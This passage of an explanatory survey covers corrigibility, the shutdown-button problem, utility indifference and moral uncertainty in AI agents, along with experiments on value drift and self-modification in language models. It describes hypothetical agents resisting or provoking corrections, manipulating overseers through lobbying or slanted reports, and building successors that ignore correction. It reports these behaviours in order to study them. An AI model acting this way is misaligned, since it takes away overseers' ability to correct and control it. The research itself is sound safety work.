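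Their chess example is more worrying. A fair coin decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for white to win if it plays white and for black to win if it plays black. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want its own side to lose. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, and the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. This loophole depends on the even odds. In the running example, swapping the overseers' two possible verdicts would raise the catastrophe view's expected weight from 20% to 80%, which is rigging under the definition.

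A riggable process can lead the agent to choose something worse on every theory it is considering. In the running example, an agent that spends 10 of its 100 units on winning over the overseers has 90 left for prevention. If it spent all 100 on prevention, it would get 10,000 points instead of 9,000 on the catastrophe view, and 500 instead of 450 on the long-run view. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never chooses an option that is worse on every theory, and that for any riggable process, some way of relabelling the reward functions makes the agent choose one.

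They offer a general fix. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging the note achieves nothing. The agent in the running example could follow the mixture its overseers would have chosen if it had never run.

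This protects the overseers' judgement from the agent, but it also keeps them from learning anything useful the agent discovers. If its work on the long-run project revealed a flaw in the long-run view, overseers who hadn't seen that work would not take the flaw into account. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers of an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. But builders want to be able to correct an agent later because they expect to get some of those decisions wrong.

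### The corrigibility problem

The alternative is to let humans change the agent while it runs and to remove its reasons for caring whether they do. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues expect a corrigible agent to let its programmers correct it, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to make sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues argue against relying on penalties for deception and for blocking a correction. They say the agent would still have an incentive to influence its programmers, and would search for ways to do so that fell outside the definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to influence its programmers.

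To study the problem in a simple form, they consider a button that shuts the agent down. The programmers have one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and want to combine them into a single function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
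4. It builds successors and subordinate agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent can combine the two functions by using the normal one if nobody presses the button and the shutdown one if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this obvious combination fails if the reward for shutting down is badly chosen. The agent will use resources to prevent the press if the reward is too low, or to cause it if the reward is too high.

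The same thing happens if the button replaces the agent's mixture. Suppose there is an even chance that the overseers will install the long-run view alone. The agent expects 24 points a unit without the correction and 10 with it, scored by the utility function it will have in each case. The average is 17, so the agent would give up to 7 points a unit to prevent the correction. If the overseers were going to install the catastrophe view alone, the agent would expect 100 points a unit after the correction and would try to make it happen.

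Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent with this problem. The agent runs a car factory and gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People eventually decide against petrol cars and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. In each period, it can build one fewer car and lobby the public instead. When electric cars were still worth 1 point after the press, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When they were worth 2.5 points, it lobbied to hasten it. It refrained from lobbying only when they were worth 2 points.

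### Utility indifference

A balance like the one in the car factory doesn't last if the designers fix it in advance. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown may begin to resist it after good luck in its normal work, or to seek it after a setback. The agent therefore has to recalculate the balance as its prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, first proposed this for an AI whose overseer has a finger on a detonator. Such an AI would normally try to take control of the detonator or the overseer, but it has no reason to if it values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion.

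In his 2015 paper, Armstrong extended the method to changes of values. When the agent goes from utility function u to utility function v, it receives

v − E[v if the change happens] + E[u if the change does not happen]

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under its new values, and the third adds what it would have expected under its old ones. In the running example, switching to the long-run view adds 24 − 10 = 14 points a unit, and switching to the catastrophe view subtracts 100 − 24 = 76. The agent expects 24 points in every case, so it has no reason to block or encourage either change. It acts fully on its old mixture until the correction, then fully on the new one.

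Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires an agent to want to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself. This agent does not meet that requirement. Soares and colleagues prove that the indifferent agent they studied would not accept even the slightest loss to make its successors obey the button. They imagine it writing software for heavy construction machines. If making the machines stop on command would delay the work by a moment, the agent leaves that feature out.

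In the running example, suppose the agent is about to build a subordinate to manage next year's budget, and the overseers may later install the long-run view. A subordinate that accepts the correction yields 0.01 fewer points per unit than one that ignores it and keeps funding prevention.

| Subordinate | If no correction comes | If one comes, on the long-run view | Compensation | Total if one comes |
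|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the correction | 23.99 | 10 | 13.99 | 23.99 |
| Ignores the correction | 24 | 5 | 19 | 24 |

By the newly installed view, ignoring the correction halves the value of the budget, but the compensation rises to cover the whole loss. The agent therefore builds the subordinate that ignores its overseers, which saves a hundredth of a point. Such an agent may be reflectively consistent, but it is not reflectively stable, because it will also accept successors that nobody can correct.

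Soares and colleagues found another fault, which they call managing the news. An agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 points if the button isn't pressed. It would get the same amount as compensation if the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. Similarly, an agent with a prevention programme that might fail could arrange for a failure to provoke a correction.

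They think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this second fault. The problem with successors seems harder to solve, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also makes it careless. Armstrong accepts that his agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this a feature of the design, though possibly an undesirable one.

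Holtman claims to have solved the problem with successors by adding a safety layer that meets all five conditions. His proofs cover a large class of worlds without forces hostile enough to break the layer. He has since reported that one of his later papers describes an agent that meets all five conditions but is still less corrigible than one would like. A proof that an agent meets them may therefore give less assurance than it seems to.

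### Why moral uncertainty does not guarantee deference

An agent with a mixture might seem corrigible already. It isn't sure which view is correct, so it has a reason to listen to people who know more. Suppose the overseers have a 95% chance of identifying the correct view. If the agent follows their verdict, it expects

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5) = 26.8

points a unit, compared with 24 if it acts alone. It therefore defers willingly.

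The objection is that this reason to defer is temporary. According to the online entry *updated deference*, the agent's best option is usually to learn its ideal goal by observing humans, but once it has learned all it can, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. Suppose that after years of observation its credence in the catastrophe view is 0.1%. It now expects 9.99 points a unit from acting alone and about 9.84 from following its overseers. The overseers are as reliable as before, but the agent's confidence now exceeds their reliability. If they told it to fund prevention, it would raise its credence to 1.9%, still below the 4.8% threshold, and keep funding the project.

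*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as part of a dispute between two AI safety groups, Yudkowsky's institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Russell's group favours machines that are unsure what humans want and try to find out. A defender of that approach can reply that an agent that has learned the correct view should be confident, and that overriding it would be a mistake. If the overseers are wrong 5% of the time and the agent 0.1% of the time, the agent is the better judge.

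That reply depends on the agent having learned the right thing. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* divides the task into finding out what humans really value and optimising for it. The first step is easier, because even an agent with bad goals would want to know what humans value to predict them. Even with moral uncertainty, then, the designers still face most of their original problem, which is making the agent care about the right target.

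Soares and colleagues illustrate a mistake about the target with an agent told to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect to stop any alarming behaviour by showing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it wants to find out, but it would still resist being switched off while it was drugging people.

In the running example, the builders could make this kind of mistake by leaving a theory out. Suppose they come to believe that both views are wrong and that a third view, to which the agent gives zero credence, is right. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a credence of zero. If the best project according to the third view scores zero on both original views, the agent will see the correction as a loss of 24 points per unit. Its uncertainty between the first two views doesn't help the builders. They could reserve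 some credence for theories nobody has thought of yet, but the agent would need scores for those theories before the reserve could affect what it does.

### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The method starts by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty.

1. Each action now includes a choice between accepting and refusing any update that arrives through a channel the builders have designated.
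2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused updates.
3. It gets that predicted value as its reward, whether or not it actually refuses.
4. It gets a small extra reward for accepting.

In symbols, if a₀ is an action that refuses updates and a₁ is the same action but accepting them, the reward for either is

Q(a₀) + δ if the agent accepts

Q(a₀) is the long-run value of the refusing version under the original goal, and δ is the small bonus. The agent receives the reward as soon as it has chosen, before it acts. It considers only that reward, so it gains nothing from keeping the same goal.

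Suppose overseers are about to delete the catastrophe view. The agent could persuade them not to by spending 2 of next year's 100 units, and the bonus is 1 point.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work openly and refuse | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Work openly and accept | 800 | 2,401 |
| Lobby and refuse | 2,352 | 2,352 |
| Lobby and accept | 2,352 | 2,353 |

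Under the original goal, the agent refuses the update if it can, and lobbies against it if it can't. After the transformation, lobbying wastes 2 units on preventing an update the agent could refuse without loss, so it works openly. If an update then arrives, accepting it yields more than refusing it, and the difference is the bonus. The agent gets the same bonus when no update arrives, so it has no incentive to provoke one, unlike an agent rewarded for each correction.

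Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that guaranteeing its survival through designated updates would never change the agent's best action. Until the first update request arrives, the agent pursues the original goal as successfully as it would have without the transformation. The proof covers goals that don't value their own survival for its own sake. To compare performance, Hudson also assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. People might well treat a corrigible agent differently, but Hudson expects that to help the agent.

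The basic transformation doesn't stop the agent from building successors that reject correction. In Hudson's recursive version, the agent can refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, as well as for itself, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. It is also penalized for creating any agent that is not recursively corrigible, by more than it could gain from doing so. In the running example, a year's budget is worth at most 2,400 points, so a penalty above that amount would outweigh the indifferent agent's incentive of a hundredth of a point per unit.

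The theorem for this version assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson does not try to give a general definition of creating an agent, and suggests that for now training a neural network on an incorrigible goal might serve as an approximation of the list. That would miss a good deal of what the agent might do, such as writing a long set of standing instructions for a contractor or funding an organisation whose charter commits it to prevention for ever. Either action could keep money flowing to prevention after the overseers had deleted the catastrophe view.

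The transformation has another gap. It discourages ways of preventing updates that take effort or resources, but Hudson notes that it gives no strict reason to avoid ways that take none. If the agent has to write a report anyway and an alarming draft takes no more effort than a neutral one, it is indifferent between them, even if the alarming one would persuade the overseers to leave the catastrophe view in place. Hudson advises making any disruption of the update system at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent. For reports, this might mean having a second system check them and penalizing the agent for each distortion found.

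Even if all of this works, an agent that accepts every authorised update keeps its 20% weight only as long as the people with access to the update channel want it to. Hudson warns that they could use corrigibility to serve private interests, and says that builders need to decide who may send updates and which updates they may send. In the running example, a change from 20% to 15% doesn't change how the agent allocates money when it maximises expected choiceworthiness, so one overseer could make it alone. The builder could require several independent overseers to approve any change that takes the weight below 4.8%, because that would end all spending on prevention.

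## Testing the mixture in systems that have been built

The checks so far show how an agent should behave if it follows its specification, but experiments are needed to show whether a real system does so. A direct test needs a known mixture, a chance for the agent to edit its own rule, repeated outside corrections, and a measure of each view's influence before and after. No published experiment appears to combine all four. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found in their survey that researchers who evaluate systems that revise their own methods of improvement mostly measure gains in capability, and seldom measure, in the same system, whether constraints survive and people can still intervene.

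### Designing a direct test

The experimenters have to set the mixture themselves, because they cannot work it out from the agent's choices. A second agent could have 40% credence in the catastrophe view, scoring prevention at 50 and the project at 0 on that view, and at 6.7 and 13.3 on the long-run view. Prevention would then total 24 and the project 8, as in the running example, so the two agents would make the same choices. Moral evidence wouldn't help tell them apart either, because they would still rank the options the same way after updating by Bayes' rule.

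A single budget decision is also a poor measure of influence, because an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness could halve the catastrophe view's weight without moving any money. The experimenters can instead vary prevention's score on the catastrophe view until the agent switches to the project. It switches at a score of 20 if the view's weight is 20%, and at 45 if the weight has fallen to 10%.

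An agent that chooses by lottery is harder to measure. Suppose the lottery selects prevention in 20% of decisions before the corrections and 15% afterwards. Experimenters would need about 900 decisions before and 900 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level.

The tests also need comparison groups. Some copies of the agent should be able to edit the rule and receive corrections, some should have only one of the two, and some neither. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a change came from the agent's edits or from the overseers. The corrections should include repeated messages from one overseer and independent messages from several, because an agent that treats corrections as evidence ought to respond differently to the two kinds.

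Finally, the experimenters should undo the corrections and measure again. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment with a suitable design, run on the language model gpt-4.1-mini. The agent began with a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. The author replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under it, and then restored the original while keeping the memories. In the running example, overseers could restore the 20% in the agent's file and then check whether its memories of working at 5% still affected its spending.

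### Reinforcement learners with fixed credences

The closest thing to an agent with a known moral mixture comes from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on four grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In the simplest version, the agent can divert the trolley towards one bystander. In others, it can push a large man onto the track, sometimes only after lying to a guard, or it can trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. The agent divides its credence between utilitarianism, which here counts all harm, and deontology, which mainly counts harm that the agent causes.

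Nash voting, one of their rules, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend during an episode. The agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted vote, and the theories learn how to vote by competing with each other. In the simplest trolley problem, both theories learned to spend all their votes on their first choice, so the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. The agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when it faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would endanger.

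Nash voting was also bad at compromise. In one version, the agent could let the trolley hit a large group, divert it towards two people, or push the large man. Diverting it was the middle option on both theories, but the agent almost never chose it. With a 20/80 mixture and a single decision to make, an agent using this rule would allocate nothing to prevention.

Their other rule, variance voting, uses each theory's actual preferences, so the theories cannot vote strategically. It divides each theory's scores by how widely they typically vary and weights the results by credence. Agents using this rule responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were similar. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added the doomsday option, the agent stopped diverting the trolley in many cases, although neither theory favoured doomsday.

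This effect can be large. In a simplified case, five people are on the track and the agent never faces any other situation. Without the doomsday option, it diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding that option raises the threshold to about 89%, because utilitarianism's scores then run from −1 to −300 and the difference between one victim and five hardly counts. The option of sabotaging long-run projects had a similar effect in the running example. An assessor who saw an agent's choices change after it gained a new option might wrongly conclude that its credences had changed.

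These experiments measure choices, but the agents could not edit their rule, and nobody corrected them repeatedly. Ecoffet and Lehman trained an agent under many different credences, supplying the current ones as an input, and showed that a designer can then change its credences without retraining it. This would make a series of corrections easy to run. But such an agent cannot resist a new credence, so we would learn little from the test about agents that can.

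The experiments date from 2020, and some later work was theoretical. In 2024, Jazon Szabo and colleagues studied which rules avoid fanaticism. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Sanjay Modgil found that adjusting credences to the situation can lead an agent to choose an option that every theory ranks lower.

In one example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. It has 60% credence in one form of utilitarianism and 40% in another. Saving the insulin scores 1 under the first theory and 4 under the second, while saving the patient scores 0 and 3, so the insulin is the better choice under both. With fixed credences, the expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for the insulin and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the patient.

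However, the robot has little computing power, so these scores are unreliable except for the second theory's score for the patient, which follows from a simple rule about saving lives. The robot therefore raises its credence in the second theory to 87% when it scores the patient, but keeps it at 40% for the insulin. The patient now scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot leaves the insulin to burn.

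This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an agent must prefer one option to another if every theory does. It happens because the robot adjusts its credences separately for each option. A weighted sum that used the same credences for both options could not produce this result. Szabo and Modgil do not consider it a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. That defence doesn't help an assessor much, because such an agent has no single credence to compare before and after a correction, and it might reject an option that both views favour even though nobody has tampered with the agent.

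### How language models rate changes to their own preferences

Developers do not normally give a large language model an explicit moral mixture, so researchers must infer its preferences from its answers. In 2025, a team did this with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They used the answers to estimate each outcome's utility and how much the model's preference varied. The largest models were fairly coherent, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes forming a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

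The team then measured how the models rated changes in their own values. They took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently and described a future in which its preference had reversed. They added these futures to the list of outcomes, estimated all the utilities again, and calculated the correlation between a model's utility for each such future and the strength of the preference it would lose. A lower correlation meant that the model more consistently rated losing a strong preference as worse than losing a weak one. The correlation fell as models became larger, so larger models rated major changes in their values less favorably relative to minor ones.

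The team cautioned that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. The score measures stated preferences about hypothetical futures, so a model could rate a reversal of its values very low and still comply with every correction. Training can also change a model's preferences regardless of how the model rates the change. The team fine-tuned one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

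An assessor could use the same method to compare prevention with long-run projects. Forced choices are probably more informative than direct questions, because the team found that GPT-4o's choices implied a preference for people from some countries over others, which the model might deny if asked directly. But the method would yield an exchange rate between the two kinds of work, and this rate is the same for the agents with 20% and 40% credence. Stated preferences also predict other behaviour imperfectly. In open-ended questions, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

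### Goals over long tasks

An agent can also drift from a goal when nobody has tried to change its values. *Technical Report* (2025) tested language model agents for goal drift in an environment where different goals required incompatible actions, so an agent's choices showed which goal it was pursuing. The agents' context grew to more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when someone pressured them to pursue another goal.

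More recent agents did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which asked them to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation. They kept to the goal well under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

Both experiments measure choices made while the agent can see the earlier record, so they do not establish a lasting disposition. They also give the agent a goal, not a division of credence. Their results still suggest that testing only agents that start with a blank record could mislead an assessor. Such an agent might keep funding prevention under heavy pressure, but a copy that took over from an agent that had stopped funding it might not start again. A test should therefore include some agents that inherit a bad record.

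Steadiness can be a bad sign too, because an agent that ignores a stranger's arguments might also ignore an overseer's correction. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because agents have difficulty pursuing goals over long contexts.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured stated beliefs and behaviour separately, as a test of the mixture would also have to. It tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, with three runs of each. Both beliefs and behaviour changed as the models accumulated context.

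### Moral judgements under repeated challenge

Asking an agent the same question many times is a poor way to predict how it will respond to a correction. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested this with language models that judge other systems' answers. The table shows how often the models changed their decisions.

| What followed the first decision | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The same question again | 1% (2 of 200) |
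| A neutral request to judge again | 0% (0 of 200) |
| Arguments against the first decision | 49% |
| Arguments against it that appealed to authority | 74% |

In another version, the researchers chose what to argue for without regard to the model's first decision. Appeals to authority then changed 31.7% of decisions. Some of those arguments would have supported what the model had already decided, which probably explains part of the drop. *Jagged Judges* (2026) covered nine models and 14 judging tasks, and found no model that was consistently robust under pressure or consistently good at correcting its mistakes.

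Those experiments concern judging in general. For moral questions, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports 129,156 judgements of everyday dilemmas by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. An agent might therefore answer differently depending on whether an overseer described a budget dispute from the prevention team's side or the project's, even with no new moral evidence.

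Training that makes a model more consistent in one respect may not help in another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that learned from moral arguments it had scored itself. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But the model's tendency to side with whoever told the story, even when both parties told it in turn, fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced both effects further, to 2.1% for order and 26.8% for siding with the narrator.

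All of these results concern stated verdicts. A change of verdict is hard to interpret because the agent may only be obeying a command. A verdict also doesn't show how much the agent's credence changed. An agent that reports whichever view it finds more plausible would change its answer if its credence in the catastrophe view went from 49% to 51%, but not if it went from 20% to 45%. Asking again in a new session, without the challenge, would help show whether anything lasting had changed.

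### Values after self-modification and further training

Experiments in which models edit their own instructions come closer to testing whether an agent would rewrite its rule. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and either adopt it or declare that it had finished.

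Each of the six models was told to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked, with three runs per task and 54 runs in all. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, but GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still did not stop. In GPT-4o's self-improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version were not in the previous one. Even so, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' prompts.

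Stroganov points out that this measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. It also doesn't measure the relative weight of the values. An agent could mention catastrophe in a hundred successive prompts while lowering its stated probability from 20% to 2%. Stopping early is not good evidence of stable values, because it may depend on how strictly a model judges its own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts, and GPT-4o rejected 3.6%.

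Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, came closest to a direct test. They had Claude Opus 5 improve programs for six tasks, with ten runs of 15 sessions for each of several value statements, including one that favoured openness to change and another that favoured conservation. In the main experiment, the system restored the original statement before every session, and on a programming contest problem, every run with the openness statement outscored every run with the conservation statement.

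When the agent could revise its statement in each session, the spread of scores on that problem shrank to about a third. Scores fell for agents that started with openness and rose for those that started with conservation. The experiment had a known starting point, let agents edit their statements, and measured the statements' influence before and after. But the agents received no outside corrections, and their value statements described ways of working, not credences in moral theories.

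The scores do not establish that the agents' values had converged. In a preliminary analysis, Liang and colleagues found that most of the revised statements had become very specific to the task and several times longer. The agents may simply have added similar practical advice. Giving them a new task with their revised statements would be a better test of whether their general dispositions had changed.

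The choice of task also affects how much influence a value seems to have. On the puzzle game 2048, the average scores for the different statements spread over 1.81 standard deviations when the agent could rewrite the whole program, but 0.70 when it could only adjust the settings of a fixed one. Similarly, an agent's mixture might make little difference when the agent chooses between two ready-made budgets and much more when it can design its own projects.

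Further training can change a model for longer than a prompt does. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on contested subjects such as immigration through two stages of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, changed the stances early and sometimes by a large amount. In a small Llama 3 model trained on a general collection of conversations, the probability of a neutral stance changed by 0.38. The second stage, preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, changed the stances very little.

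The researchers still measured what the models said, but these changes are in the models themselves rather than dependent on a prompt, so they are closer to lasting dispositions. If a moral mixture behaved the same way, an assessor who started monitoring after the first stage would see hardly any movement, even if an ordinary set of conversations had already moved the catastrophe view well away from 20%. Overseers who then tried to restore the 20% by rating the agent's answers might have little effect.
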